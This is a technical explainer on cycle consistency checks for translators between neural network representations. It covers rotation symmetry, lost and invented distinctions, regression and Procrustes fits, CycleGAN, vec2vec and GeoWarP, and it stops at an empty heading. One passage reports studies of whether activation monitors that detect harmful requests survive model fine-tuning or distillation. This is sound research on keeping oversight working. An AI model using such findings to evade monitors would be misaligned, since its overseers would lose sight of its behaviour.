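# Cycle consistency checks for translations between neural representations

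## What a round trip between two representations shows

A neural network converts each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into vectors, which are lists of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long. Each vector is a representation of the input. Researchers can read it from a chosen layer or from the network's output, where it is called an embedding. Two networks given the same sentence compute different vectors, often of different lengths. A cycle consistency check tests a translator between the two networks' representations by translating a vector from network A's space into network B's, translating the result back, and comparing the final vector with the original.

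The check needs an outward map, F, from A's space to B's, and a return map, G, from B's space to A's. One round trip starts with a representation x from A and compares G(F(x)) with x. The other starts with a representation y that B computed and compares F(G(y)) with y. The difference between start and finish is the round-trip error. The check is appealing mainly because neither comparison requires knowing the correct translation. But the two trips detect different faults, and passing one does not guarantee passing the other.

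The round-trip check comes from human translation, where a second translator puts the translated text back into the original language for comparison with the original. Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, studied the practice with 94 bilinguals from the University of Guam, who translated or back-translated six essays across ten languages. *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (2016) used the round trip to provide feedback to two machine translators. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, applied it to images with CycleGAN, which learns to turn horses into zebras and back without matching pairs of photographs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, took a similar approach to text embeddings with their vec2vec method.

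### Why the coordinates do not match

Two networks trained on similar data can still need a translator, because their coordinates can differ even when the relations among their points are nearly the same. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained a small image-compressing network on handwritten digits several times from scratch. The network represented each image as two numbers, so they could plot the results. Each run gave a cloud of points with nearly the same internal distances but different absolute coordinates. They then compared about 20,000 words in two pretrained sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same word was 0.01, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When they instead described each word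 by its similarity to 300 anchor words, the figure rose to 0.86, which shows that the relations among the words were largely the same in both sets.

Whole-text embeddings behave similarly. Jha and colleagues compared five embedding models in ten pairings, and seven pairs had raw cosine similarities within 0.04 of zero. The other three had similarities between 0.38 and 0.68. Both models in each of those three pairs were built on BERT, an older language model, which may explain the higher values.

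Part of the reason is a symmetry in the arithmetic. *QuaRot* (2024) sketches a theorem on which one can rotate the activations passing between a transformer's blocks, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's output exactly as it was. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the short version. Suppose a block computes W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is a nonlinear operation, and let Q be any rotation, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Replace x with Qx, W_in with W_in Qᵀ, and W_out with Q W_out. Then

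W_in Qᵀ Q x = W_in x,

so σ receives the same numbers as before, and the block's output is the old output turned by Q, ready for the next block to undo in the same way. Every choice of Q gives a network with identical behaviour and different coordinates.

The symmetry isn't perfect. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* notes that LayerNorm, a common normalising step, singles out one direction by subtracting the mean of the entries. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports an experiment that randomly rotated a network's early layers, froze them and retrained the rest. It found that individual neurons' directions matter to some degree, but it found no common set of neuron directions across independently trained networks.

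*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) gives evidence that rotation accounts for nearly all of the mismatch between networks that differ only in their random initialization. McCann took nine separately trained copies of a small language model, Pythia-70m, and learned a dictionary of features from one copy's activations. Applied to another copy, the dictionary reconstructed activations worse than always guessing the mean would. After one fitted rotation, the share of variance it explained was within 0.025 of its value on the original copy. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that even language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. But when the two spaces differ in dimension, no rotation maps one onto the whole of the other, so F and G cannot simply be rotations.

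Models fine-tuned or distilled from a common base are a partial exception, since training starts them in the same coordinates. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes (simple linear classifiers that read a representation) to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to each model's successors. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet on the main test set the probes' AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, changed by no more than 0.027. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found larger losses: after fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% of frozen probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC, depending on the method. The two results are partly compatible, because Tsatsos trained on a prompt set called XSTest, and the XSTest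 probe was also the most robust of Duan's four, with large drops in only 8% of cases, against 57% for a probe that detects private information. Still, even models with a common base sometimes need a translation between their representations. Realigning the activations, without any new labels, repaired all 111 of the stale cases that Duan set out to fix.

### What people want to carry across

Researchers usually translate between representations because rebuilding every tool for every new model takes a lot of work, but the same map does not work for every tool. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) distinguish two cases in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. In the first, a concept such as truthfulness can be represented as a direction in A's space, which a researcher adds to a hidden state to steer the model's behaviour. The outward map F translates this direction because a direction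 is a displacement. If F multiplies by a matrix M_F, the direction d becomes M_F d.

A classifier is a different kind of object. It assigns a score w·x to a representation x in A. To use it on a representation y from B, one first has to express y in A's terms, as roughly M_G y (leaving out a constant), and then

w·(M_G y) = (M_Gᵀ w)·y.

The return map allows the classifier to be used on B. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between three language models from different families, using neutral text. They found that transferred probes achieved 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Transferred steering directions usually kept less of their effect.

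A goal can be translated between representations in the same way as a classifier, because both assign values to states. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its model of the world after its designers have defined its goal in terms of the old one. For example, an agent with a classical model of physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. De Blanc proposes finding a map from new states to old ones and scoring each new state by the old state it corresponds to. If the map sends two new states to the same old state, the translated goal must value them equally, even if people would want it to distinguish between them.

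### Lost distinctions and invented ones

A small example with animals shows what each round trip can detect, although real representations are continuous. Suppose A distinguishes cat, dog, wolf and fox, while B has only cat, domestic canine and wild canine. F maps each animal in A to the category in B that contains it. G must map "wild canine" to a single animal, in this case wolf.

| Start | After the first map | Return |
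|---|---|---|
| A: cat | cat | cat |
| A: dog | domestic canine | dog |
| A: wolf | wild canine | wolf |
| A: fox | wild canine | **wolf** |
| B: cat | cat | cat |
| B: domestic canine | dog | domestic canine |
| B: wild canine | wolf | wild canine |

The trip from A fails only on foxes. The difference between wolf and fox is a lost distinction, meaning one that is present in the source representation but absent after translation. Changing G would not fix this, because G receives the same input for both animals. If it returned "fox" instead, the trip would fail on wolves. If the outputs were vectors and G minimised squared error, it would return a weighted average of the wolf and fox vectors, which represents neither animal.

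Meanwhile the trip from B is perfect. Someone who ran only that one would report a flawless pair of translators.

In the reverse case, A has a single category, "bird", and B has "sparrow" and "gull". F has to translate "bird" into one of the two species, such as "sparrow", and G translates both species into "bird". A round trip from A is perfect, because "bird" becomes "sparrow" and then "bird" again. But F has added a species that nothing in A's representation supports. This invented distinction does harm whenever a tool in B relies on it, because every gull that A represents as "bird" becomes "sparrow" in B. Only the round trip from B exposes the problem, since "gull" becomes "bird" and comes back as "sparrow".

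Surveyors who check translated questionnaires by back-translation have the same problem. English has one "you", where many languages have a formal and an informal one. The translation company cApStAn points out in *why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* that either form is likely to come back as "you", so the check can pass even when the translator chose the wrong one.

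In both examples, a round trip tests whether the distinctions in its starting space survive. If G(F(x)) equals x for every x in A, then F never sends two of A's representations to the same place, because G could not then tell them apart. But B may still have further distinctions that F fills in arbitrarily. Zhu and colleagues therefore asked for both trips to succeed, which makes F and G exact inverses. If the two spaces have the same dimension and both maps are linear, a perfect trip in one direction implies a perfect trip in the other. This does not hold for spaces of different sizes. With four animals on one side and three categories on the other, the round trip starting from the animals must fail.

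In De Blanc's worked example, an agent that believed its corridor had four positions learns that it has five. De Blanc searched by computer for a pair of probabilistic maps that would let each model of the corridor simulate the other, then multiplied them in each order to get the two round trips. From four positions to five and back, each position returns to itself with probability at least 0.85. From five to four and back, the two ends still return to themselves with near certainty, but the middle position does so with probability only 0.276 and otherwise lands mostly on one of its neighbours. De Blanc describes both products as close to the identity, though this description fits the second less well. The loss doesn't matter for the agent's actual goal of standing at the right-hand end, but it would matter a great deal if the goal were to stand in the exact middle.

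The asymmetry also appears in language models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model in each of three families. They inserted the returned representation into the model it came from and measured the increase in next-token prediction loss. Going from small to large and back raised the loss by under 1% in every family. Going from large to small and back raised it by 1.4% for GPT-2, 4.7% for Pythia and 13% for Gemma-2, as one would expect if the larger model represents distinctions that the smaller space cannot hold. These conditions favoured accurate round trips, because the maps were trained with a penalty on round-trip error in both directions.

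In the Gemma pair, the small model's representation was almost unchanged after being translated into the large model's space and back. But when Chen and colleagues let the large model continue from the translated representation instead of translating it back, the large model's loss was 39% higher than normal, and higher than the small model's own. F's output contained enough information for G to recover the original, but it was a poor substitute for what the large model would have computed itself.

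A failed round trip does not show which translation is at fault. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) makes this point about translating between formal and ordinary language. If a fox returns as a wolf, B may be unable to represent foxes, or F may have put foxes in the right place and G translated them back incorrectly. Successful round trips in both directions show that distinctions survive, but the translations may still match them to the wrong counterparts. *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (2026) demonstrates this with a small construction.

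### Training objective, held-out check, alarm

People use the same comparison for three different jobs, and a low error means something different in each.

A developer can train the maps to reduce the round-trip error by adding the error of both trips to the training objective. This added term is the cycle-consistency loss. Jha and colleagues describe it as a substitute for matched pairs (representations of the same input from both networks), which their setting lacks. Zhu and colleagues tried the loss in one direction only and found it insufficient to determine the translation, which fits the bird example. After training with this loss, a low round-trip error on the training data mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

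The tester also measures the error on held-out inputs, which were not used to fit the maps. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connected five language models to one shared space of 3,072 dimensions and measured the fraction of each model's variance that survived the trip into that space and back. This fraction is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the error of always predicting the mean. Four of the models scored about 0.99. The fifth, OLMo, scored 0.77, which Kim and colleagues attributed to compressing its 4,096 dimensions into 3,072. OLMo's vectors in the shared space still picked out the matching text from another model more than 99% of the time. But the round trip lost nearly a quarter of OLMo's variance, and an average of this kind can't show which distinctions were lost with it.

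The third use is to flag individual problem inputs while the system is running, when no correct answer is available. *Round-Trip Consistency* (Scheinker, 2026) does this for a single model that predicts a physical system forwards or backwards in time, so the translation is between present and future states, not between two networks. Scheinker ran the model forward several steps and then back, and measured how far it ended from where it began. On simulations of magnetised fluid, this discrepancy had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true prediction error among predictions of the same length. It also picked out a type of flow absent from the training data.

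Scheinker calls the check necessary but not sufficient, and gives a condition under which a quiet alarm is good evidence. Put in terms of F and G for a single step, it goes as follows. Let y be the representation that B itself computes for the input, and let r be the round-trip error, the distance from G(F(x)) to x. Let δ be the distance from G(y) to x, meaning the error G makes even when it receives the right vector. Suppose also that G never shrinks the distance between two of B's vectors by more than a factor μ, so that the distance from G(a) to G(b) is at least μ times the distance from a to b. Then the triangle inequality gives

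distance from F(x) to y ≤ (r + δ) / μ.

The left-hand side is the one-way error, which is the quantity of interest. When μ is well above zero and δ is small, a small r guarantees a good translation. The guarantee disappears as μ approaches zero, because a return map that sends different vectors to nearly the same place can hide the outward map's mistakes. In the bird example, μ is exactly zero because G sends sparrow and gull to the same place, so a round-trip check that starts from A can't detect any gull that F turns into a sparrow.

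## Fitting the outward and return maps

Building a pair of translators requires finding out whether matched pairs are available, deciding whether the maps should be linear, and choosing how to obtain the return map. These decisions determine how much a round-trip check can reveal. For example, if the return map G is the exact inverse of the outward map F, every round trip succeeds, however badly F translates.

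### Fits from matched pairs

Matched pairs are available whenever a researcher can run both networks on the same inputs. Each input i then gives a vector x_i from A and a vector y_i from B. After subtracting each network's average vector, the researcher looks for a matrix M_F that brings M_F x_i close to y_i. Least squares regression chooses the matrix with the smallest total squared error,

Σ ‖M_F x_i − y_i‖²,

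and calculus gives the answer directly:

M_F = C_yx C_xx⁻¹.

Here C_xx = Σ x_i x_iᵀ measures how A's coordinates vary together, and C_yx = Σ y_i x_iᵀ measures how B's coordinates vary with A's.

The formula breaks down when there are fewer pairs than dimensions, because C_xx then has no inverse. With 500 pairs of 768-dimensional embeddings, infinitely many matrices reproduce every pair exactly, and most of them would translate new inputs badly. Even with plenty of pairs, directions in which A's vectors hardly vary yield unreliable coefficients. Ridge regression deals with both problems by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared entries of M_F, which changes the answer to

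M_F = C_yx (C_xx + λI)⁻¹.

Along a principal direction of A's data with total squared variation s, ridge regression multiplies the least squares coefficient by s/(s + λ). If λ is 10, a direction with s = 1,000 keeps 99% of its coefficient and a direction with s = 1 keeps 9%. The researcher picks λ by testing several values on held-out pairs. Choosing λ this way usually improves the average translation, but a distinction that matters for only a few inputs may lie in a direction with little variation. Ridge regression can therefore lose a distinction that both networks represent.

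Orthogonal Procrustes is a more restrictive fit, in which F may only rotate or reflect the space. The restriction makes sense if two networks differ mainly by a rotation, as McCann found for retrained copies of Pythia-70m. It minimises the same squared error over matrices Q for which QᵀQ is the identity. Since Q leaves the length of every x_i unchanged, expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on Q, and the task becomes to maximise

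Σ y_iᵀ Q x_i = trace(Qᵀ C_yx).

A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, writes C_yx as U S Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries. The quantity to maximise is then trace(S VᵀQᵀU). The matrix VᵀQᵀU is itself orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the maximum comes when it equals the identity. That gives

Q = U Vᵀ.

Procrustes can never have a lower error than least squares on the pairs used for fitting, because least squares minimizes over all matrices, including the orthogonal ones. Procrustes has the advantage that it uses about half as many free parameters and cannot shrink any direction, but it also cannot correct for a direction that one network stretches relative to the other.

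A neural network can replace the matrix when the relation between the spaces is nonlinear. Fitting a network requires more pairs, and there is no formula for the best fit or, usually, for the inverse. A successful round trip is also less informative with a network. If a linear map translates several thousand varied vectors correctly, those vectors largely determine how it maps the rest. A flexible network can return its training vectors accurately and still map nearby vectors very differently.

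### Where the return map comes from

With matched pairs, the researcher can fit G separately by regressing A's vectors on B's. This fit doesn't use F's output, so G cannot be fitted to compensate for F's errors. The alternatives are to compute G as the inverse of F or to train the two maps together.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose A and B each represent an input by a single number, scaled to have variance 1, and the two numbers have correlation r. Least squares gives F(x) = rx and, fitted separately, G(y) = ry, so a round trip from A turns x into r²x. The outward translation has an FVE (fraction of variance explained) of r², while the round trip has an FVE of 1 − (1 − r²)². The table compares this method with the alternatives for two closely related networks (r² = 0.8) and two weakly related ones (r² = 0.2).

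| Outward map and return map | One-way FVE, r² = 0.8 | Round-trip FVE, r² = 0.8 | One-way FVE, r² = 0.2 | Round-trip FVE, r² = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, each fitted separately | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Least squares, with the inverse as G | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, with the transpose as G | 0.79 | 1.00 | −0.11 | 1.00 |

Only the separately fitted return map gives a worse round trip when the networks have less in common. The Procrustes map in the last row translates worse than always guessing the mean, yet its round trip is perfect. Even the separate fit overstates translation quality, with a round-trip score of 0.96 when the translation itself scores 0.80. F(x) contains only the part of y that x can predict, so the round trip doesn't test G on the rest of y. In many dimensions, the same calculation applies to each pair of suitably chosen directions.

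Fitting the maps separately also has a drawback. The researcher fits G to real vectors from B but then applies it to F's outputs, which are typically less spread out. A nonlinear G may map these outputs poorly, so the round trip can fail even when each map works well on real vectors.

Joint training removes that mismatch. Chen and colleagues trained their maps jointly on matched pairs, with a penalty on round-trip error. The penalty can help both maps as long as the pairs keep F's output close to B's real vectors. But if the other constraints are weak, F can pass information to G in a form that has no meaning in B.

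Fitting either map by regression requires matched pairs to supply the target outputs. Without them, most methods either train F and G together or find a near-rotation that is easy to invert. A successful round trip is weakest as evidence in these two cases, and users also have no pairs for measuring the one-way error.

### Training on unpaired collections

CycleGAN is the standard example of joint training. Zhu and colleagues start from a collection of items from A and another from B, with no information about which corresponds to which. Alongside F and G they train two discriminators. The discriminator D_B receives an item and outputs the probability that it is a real member of B's collection and not an output of F, and D_A does the same for A and G. The adversarial term for the outward map is

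L_adv(F, D_B) = E_y[log D_B(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D_B(F(x)))],

where E_x and E_y are averages over the two collections. The term for the return map swaps the roles:

L_adv(G, D_A) = E_x[log D_A(x)] + E_y[log(1 − D_A(G(y)))].

The cycle-consistency loss adds up the absolute differences left after each round trip:

L_cyc = E_x‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + E_y‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁.

The full objective is

L_adv(F, D_B) + L_adv(G, D_A) + λ L_cyc.

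Training adjusts the discriminators to increase this quantity and the translators to reduce it, with λ set to 10. In practice, Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable. They also trained the discriminators on a store of 50 earlier outputs as well as the newest ones.

The adversarial terms compare collections of vectors, so they cannot determine which vector in A should map to which vector in B. If A and B each contain three vectors, there are six ways to assign each vector in A to a different vector in B. All six produce exactly B's collection, so even a perfect discriminator could not tell them apart. With n vectors there are n! such assignments, and Zhu and colleagues point out that a large enough network can learn any of them.

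The cycle term does not distinguish between these assignments either, since each has an inverse that returns every vector to its original value. It does penalise maps that send different inputs to the same output. Adversarial training on its own often ends in mode collapse, where F gives the same output for every input, and no G can undo that. The adversarial terms rule out a trivial solution to the cycle term. If A and B have the same dimension, F and G can both leave every vector unchanged, which makes the round-trip error zero without translating anything.

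Zhu and colleagues tested the terms on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which every pixel has a category label. In translating photographs into label maps, a model trained with the cycle term alone labeled 10% of pixels correctly, compared with 53% for the adversarial terms alone and 58% for the full objective. The 53% is misleading because that model had collapsed, producing the same label map for every photograph. Street scenes are presumably similar enough for one fixed map to get half the pixels right. A stricter measure, the average overlap between predicted and true regions of each category, rose from 0.07 with the adversarial terms alone to 0.16 with the full objective.

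Zhu and colleagues tested the translation from labels to photographs by running a separate labelling network on the generated photographs. It labelled 52% of pixels correctly when the photographs came from a model trained with the full objective, 51% with the adversarial terms alone, and 55% with the cycle term in just one direction. They conclude that both kinds of term are critical, but only the results for photographs to labels clearly support this. A similar translation network trained on matched pairs reached 85% for labels and 71% for photographs.

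If neither kind of term determines the correspondence, something else must be steering CycleGAN towards sensible translations. This is probably in part the design of its networks, which favours changing colours and textures over changing shapes. That design suits translation between horses and zebras. Turning dogs into cats requires changing shapes, and when Zhu and colleagues tried it, the network learned to alter the picture as little as possible. They suggest that the design may be the cause.

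For translating paintings into photographs, CycleGAN adds an identity loss, which penalises F for altering an image that already belongs to B. Without it, CycleGAN often turned daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets, which satisfied the adversarial and cycle terms equally well. Embeddings from unrelated models offer no comparable guidance, because they have no spatial layout to preserve and leaving their coordinates unchanged is no more likely to be right than any other map.

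### What the theory guarantees

In *On Translation and Reconstruction Guarantees of the Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*, Chakrabarty and Das prove that cycle-trained translators can succeed, though in a narrower sense than translating correctly. They show that suitable networks exist whose translated data approach the target distribution as the number of samples grows. They also prove that the total round-trip discrepancy is at most twice the sum of the discrepancies of the two translations, so good translation in both directions ensures cycle consistency.

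The proof of the second result redefines the cycle loss as the distance between the distributions of the original and returned data. Chakrabarty and Das call this a stronger notion of the loss. It is stricter about small shifts that affect every point, but it does not detect when points trade places. Suppose A and B have the same distribution, symmetric about zero, and that F leaves every vector unchanged while G reverses its sign. Both translations match their target distributions perfectly, so the redefined loss is zero. Yet every x returns as −x, which the usual round-trip error would detect. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that individual inputs return to where they started, let alone that F sends them to the right place.

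Sun, Shen and Feng (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into CycleGAN*, keep the usual definition and bound how far the trained maps fall short of the lowest possible value of the full objective. With high probability the shortfall is at most proportional to

N^(−α/(3+2d)),

where N is the number of training samples, d is the dimension, and α is a smoothness constant between 1 and 2. (They set N to the larger of the two samples, although the terms in their proof depend on the smaller.)

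For embeddings with 768 dimensions, the exponent is smaller than 0.0013, so increasing the number of samples from one to a million lowers the bound by less than 2%. The construction also needs networks about 1.2 million units wide and, for a million samples, nearly a thousand layers deep. Real data occupy a small part of the space and training does much better in practice, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

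A more basic limitation is that the objective can reach its lowest value, zero, when the translation is wrong. Sun and colleagues show that zero is attainable by using the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other while moving the points as little as possible. That map need not be the correct translation. For example, if both spaces contain the same round cloud of points and B's coordinates are a rotation of A's, the optimal transport map leaves every point where it is, whereas the correct translation would rotate them.

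### vec2vec

Jha and colleagues adapted this approach to text embeddings, partly to show that someone who stole a database of embeddings could extract private text from it. Since embeddings lack the spatial layout that helps with images, their method, vec2vec, adds constraints on the relations between vectors.

Each model has an input adapter, a small network that converts its embeddings into a shared format, and an output adapter that converts them back. Between them is a backbone, T, which all translations use. If I_A and O_A are the input and output adapters for model A, and I_B and O_B those for model B, then

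F(x) = O_B(T(I_A(x))) and G(y) = O_A(T(I_B(y))).

F and G therefore share their central part, and a round trip passes through T twice. This design is almost the opposite of fitting the two maps separately.

The training objective combines four kinds of loss.

- The adversarial losses use four discriminators. Two compare translated embeddings with real ones in each model's space, as in CycleGAN. The other two work on the output of T, and push the vectors that come from A and from B towards the same distribution there.
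- The reconstruction loss sends x through I_A, T and O_A, without going through B's space, and penalises the squared distance from the original. It does the same for B.
- The cycle-consistency loss is the squared error of both round trips.
- The pairwise-similarity loss, which Jha and colleagues call vector space preservation, compares dot products within a batch of translated vectors with dot products within a batch of real vectors from the space they were translated into. The aim is to keep the relations between texts intact. The formula in the paper compares the two batches entry by entry, although without matched pairs the entries come from different texts.

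For the main experiments, Jha and colleagues used five embedding models: gtr, gte, e5, stella and granite. They trained each translator on two non-overlapping sets of a million passages each from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. Each training run took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

They then tested the translators on 65,536 passages from the same collection, in batches of 8,192. For each translated vector, they ranked the 8,192 real target embeddings by similarity, so random guessing would give the correct one an average rank of about 4,096. Across the 20 directions, top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.82 (e5 to gtr) to 1.00, and the mean rank of the correct embedding ranged from 1.00 to 5.19. The average cosine similarity to the correct embedding ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

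The strongest evidence comes from models with different underlying architectures, where the untranslated vectors had a top-1 score of 0.00 in every case and vec2vec scored between 0.82 and 1.00. For gte, e5 and stella, which all build on BERT, the untranslated vectors already scored at least 0.99. Translation made these vectors more similar to their targets but did not improve retrieval much, and from gte to e5 it made retrieval slightly worse. The mean rank there went from 1.00 to 5.19 even though 99% of translations still ranked the right text first, so in the remaining 1% the right text ranked hundreds of places down on average.

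Cosine similarity alone can miss large differences in translation quality. Jha and colleagues compared vec2vec with optimal transport, which matched the two sets of vectors directly and was even given embeddings of the same texts on both sides. From gtr to e5, both methods' outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to the correct embeddings, but top-1 retrieval accuracy was 0.00 for optimal transport and 0.84 for vec2vec.

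Less similar models were harder to translate between. With CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, top-1 retrieval ranged from 0.00 to 0.72 depending on the partner model and the direction. It was 0.35 from granite to CLIP and 0.72 from CLIP to granite. Qwen, an embedding model with four billion parameters, did better in its one pairing, with 0.92 from gte to Qwen and 0.88 from Qwen to gte, but the test used only 1,024 candidates and training took 20 days.

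With a million gtr embeddings but only 10,000 from gte, top-1 retrieval from gte to gtr was 0.01. It rose to 0.81 with 50,000 gte embeddings and stopped improving beyond 500,000, at 0.92.

To see which losses mattered, Jha and colleagues removed them in turn from the translator from gte to gtr.

| Version | Cosine similarity | Top-1 retrieval | Mean rank (4,096 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.75 | 0.91 | 2.64 |
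| Without the pairwise-similarity loss | 0.58 | 0.00 | 4,197 |
| Without the cycle-consistency loss | 0.50 | 0.00 | 3,941 |
| Without the adversarial loss on the shared space | 0.49 | 0.00 | 3,897 |
| Without the pairwise-similarity and cycle-consistency losses | 0.47 | 0.00 | 3,365 |
| Without tuning the training settings | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4,012 |

Taken at face value, the retrieval results show that the cycle-consistency loss was necessary but not sufficient for this translator to learn the right correspondence. Retrieval failed completely without the cycle loss, and also when the cycle loss was present but the pairwise-similarity loss was missing.

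The claim that the loss was necessary is less certain, because vec2vec is sensitive to its random starting point. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators from different starting points for a pair of related models and 15 for an unrelated pair (the paper labels both pairs e5 to gte, evidently a misprint). Within ten passes through the data, 14 of the 15 runs for the related pair reached a top-1 score of at least 0.80, and the other reached 0.72. Only 3 of the 15 runs for the unrelated pair reached 0.80.

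The models gte and gtr are also unrelated, and the paper's count of fully trained models is consistent with one run for each version in the table. If four in five runs fail even when every loss is used, one failed run without the cycle loss is weak evidence that removing it caused the failure. There is much stronger evidence that the cycle loss was not sufficient, since the 12 runs with unrelated models that fell short also used it.

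The main results come from the best of several runs with different starting points. Retrieval scores require matched pairs, so someone without them would need another signal to choose the best run. Round-trip error is an obvious candidate, but the published tables contain only one-way measures, so they don't show whether the failed runs also had higher round-trip error.

### Alignment without a cycle loss

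*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) aligned the same five models without cycle training, using a linear map built mostly from Procrustes fits. Procrustes requires pairs, so the method first constructs approximate ones.

It first subtracts the mean from each set of embeddings and scales every vector to length 1. It then divides each set into 20 clusters and computes the similarity between every two cluster centres. If the two spaces have similar geometry, the centres should have similar relations in both, even though the texts are different. The method looks for the matching π of A's centres to B's that maximises

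Σ S^A_ij S^B_π(i)π(j),

where S^A_ij is the cosine similarity between centres i and j in A, S^B is its counterpart in B, and the sum runs over all pairs of centres. This is a quadratic assignment problem, which is hard to solve exactly but manageable for 20 centres by trying many starting points and keeping the best result.

A single matching is often wrong, so Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times. The method then describes each text by its 600 similarities to the matched centres. These descriptions are the relative representations of Moschella and colleagues, with cluster centres in place of anchor words. They are comparable across models, so the method can pair each vector from A with the average of the 50 vectors from B whose descriptions are most similar. A Procrustes fit to these artificial pairs gives the first version of F.

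Refinement then takes 50 to 100 steps. Each step translates a sample of A's vectors with the current F, pairs each result with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in B, and fits a new rotation to the pairs. A final correction does something similar with 500 clusters. For translation from gte to stella, cosine similarity rose from 0.42 after the first fit to 0.70 after the repeated steps and 0.71 after the final correction.

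Dar used about 26,000 texts for each model and tested on 8,192 others. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Top-1 retrieval was between 0.96 and 1.00 in all 20 directions and varied very little over three runs.

| Translation | vec2vec top-1 | vec2vec mean rank | mini-vec2vec top-1 | mini-vec2vec mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte to stella | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
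| granite to gtr | 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| stella to gtr | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| gte to gtr | 0.91 | 2.64 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| gtr to e5 | 0.84 | 2.88 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| e5 to gtr | 0.82 | 2.56 | 0.96 | 1.10 |

The final cosine similarities, between 0.49 and 0.71, are lower than vec2vec's, but the figures aren't comparable. Dar notes that the mean vector accounts for roughly 30% to 70% of an embedding's length. Leaving it in makes all the vectors from one model similar to each other, which probably also explains why the optimal transport baseline had high cosine similarity but no successful retrieval.

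These results show that neither nonlinear maps nor a cycle loss is necessary for these models. The results depend on the models sharing a geometry, and they don't fully solve the problem of choosing a good run without pairs. Between gtr and gte, the method often settled on a worse solution with 20 clusters, and Dar increased the number to 30 for that pair. The failures were mild, with top-1 retrieval around 0.90, but a user without matched pairs would have had difficulty noticing them.

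Using the transpose of F as G tests very little. Each refinement step averages the old matrix with the new rotation, and averaging two different rotations shrinks some directions slightly, so the transpose is not an exact inverse. The round-trip error therefore mostly measures how much successive fits differed. Running the whole procedure again from B to A is a better test, because two runs that produced unrelated correspondences would not undo each other, although both could still produce the same wrong correspondence.

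*Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès et al., 2026) develops the approach further in a method called GeoWarP, which also has no cycle loss. GeoWarP still matches clusters but solves the assignment problem with a stronger algorithm, the choice that mattered most in the paper's tests. It then alternates between matching vectors one to one, in batches of 10,000, and fitting an orthogonal map to the matches. If the spaces differ in dimension, the map places the smaller one inside the larger without stretching it.

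Schnaus and colleagues compared the three methods on ten pairs of text encoders, measuring the fraction of candidates that lie closer to a translated vector than the correct one does. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. GeoWarP scored 0.0000, mini-vec2vec 0.0003 and vec2vec 0.41. The vec2vec score differs greatly from the results of Jha and colleagues, largely because it is an average over random starting points. Schnaus and colleagues argue that results should be averaged because nobody can pick out the best run without supervision.

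The researchers also tried the harder task of aligning image models with language models, using separate sets of pictures and captions. GeoWarP's average score was 0.154 (lower is better), against 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, while vec2vec was generally close to chance. CLIP, trained on 400 million matched images and texts, scored 0.0006. GeoWarP's map could match pictures and captions by broad subject, but often could not match a particular picture to its caption.

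Across seven scientific fields, the similarity of the two spaces' internal geometry accounted for 69% of the variation in how well GeoWarP aligned them. But the usual measures of that similarity require matched samples, so someone who has none cannot use them to predict poor alignment. Schnaus and colleagues describe predicting success from unpaired data alone as an open problem.

A few matched pairs help a lot. GeoWarP can use them to match clusters and to fit the orthogonal map. In one test with images and captions, its score with up to 20 pairs was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best competing method given the same pairs. Most competing methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to match what GeoWarP achieved with none.

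## Measuring the error and finding which distinctions changed

Once F and G exist, the tester runs held-out inputs through F and then G, and compares each returned vector x̂ with the original x. The usual measures can give very different results for the same translator, and none of them shows which distinctions changed. When matched pairs are available, the tester can also use these measures for the one-way error, comparing F(x) with B's own vector y.

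### What each measure misses

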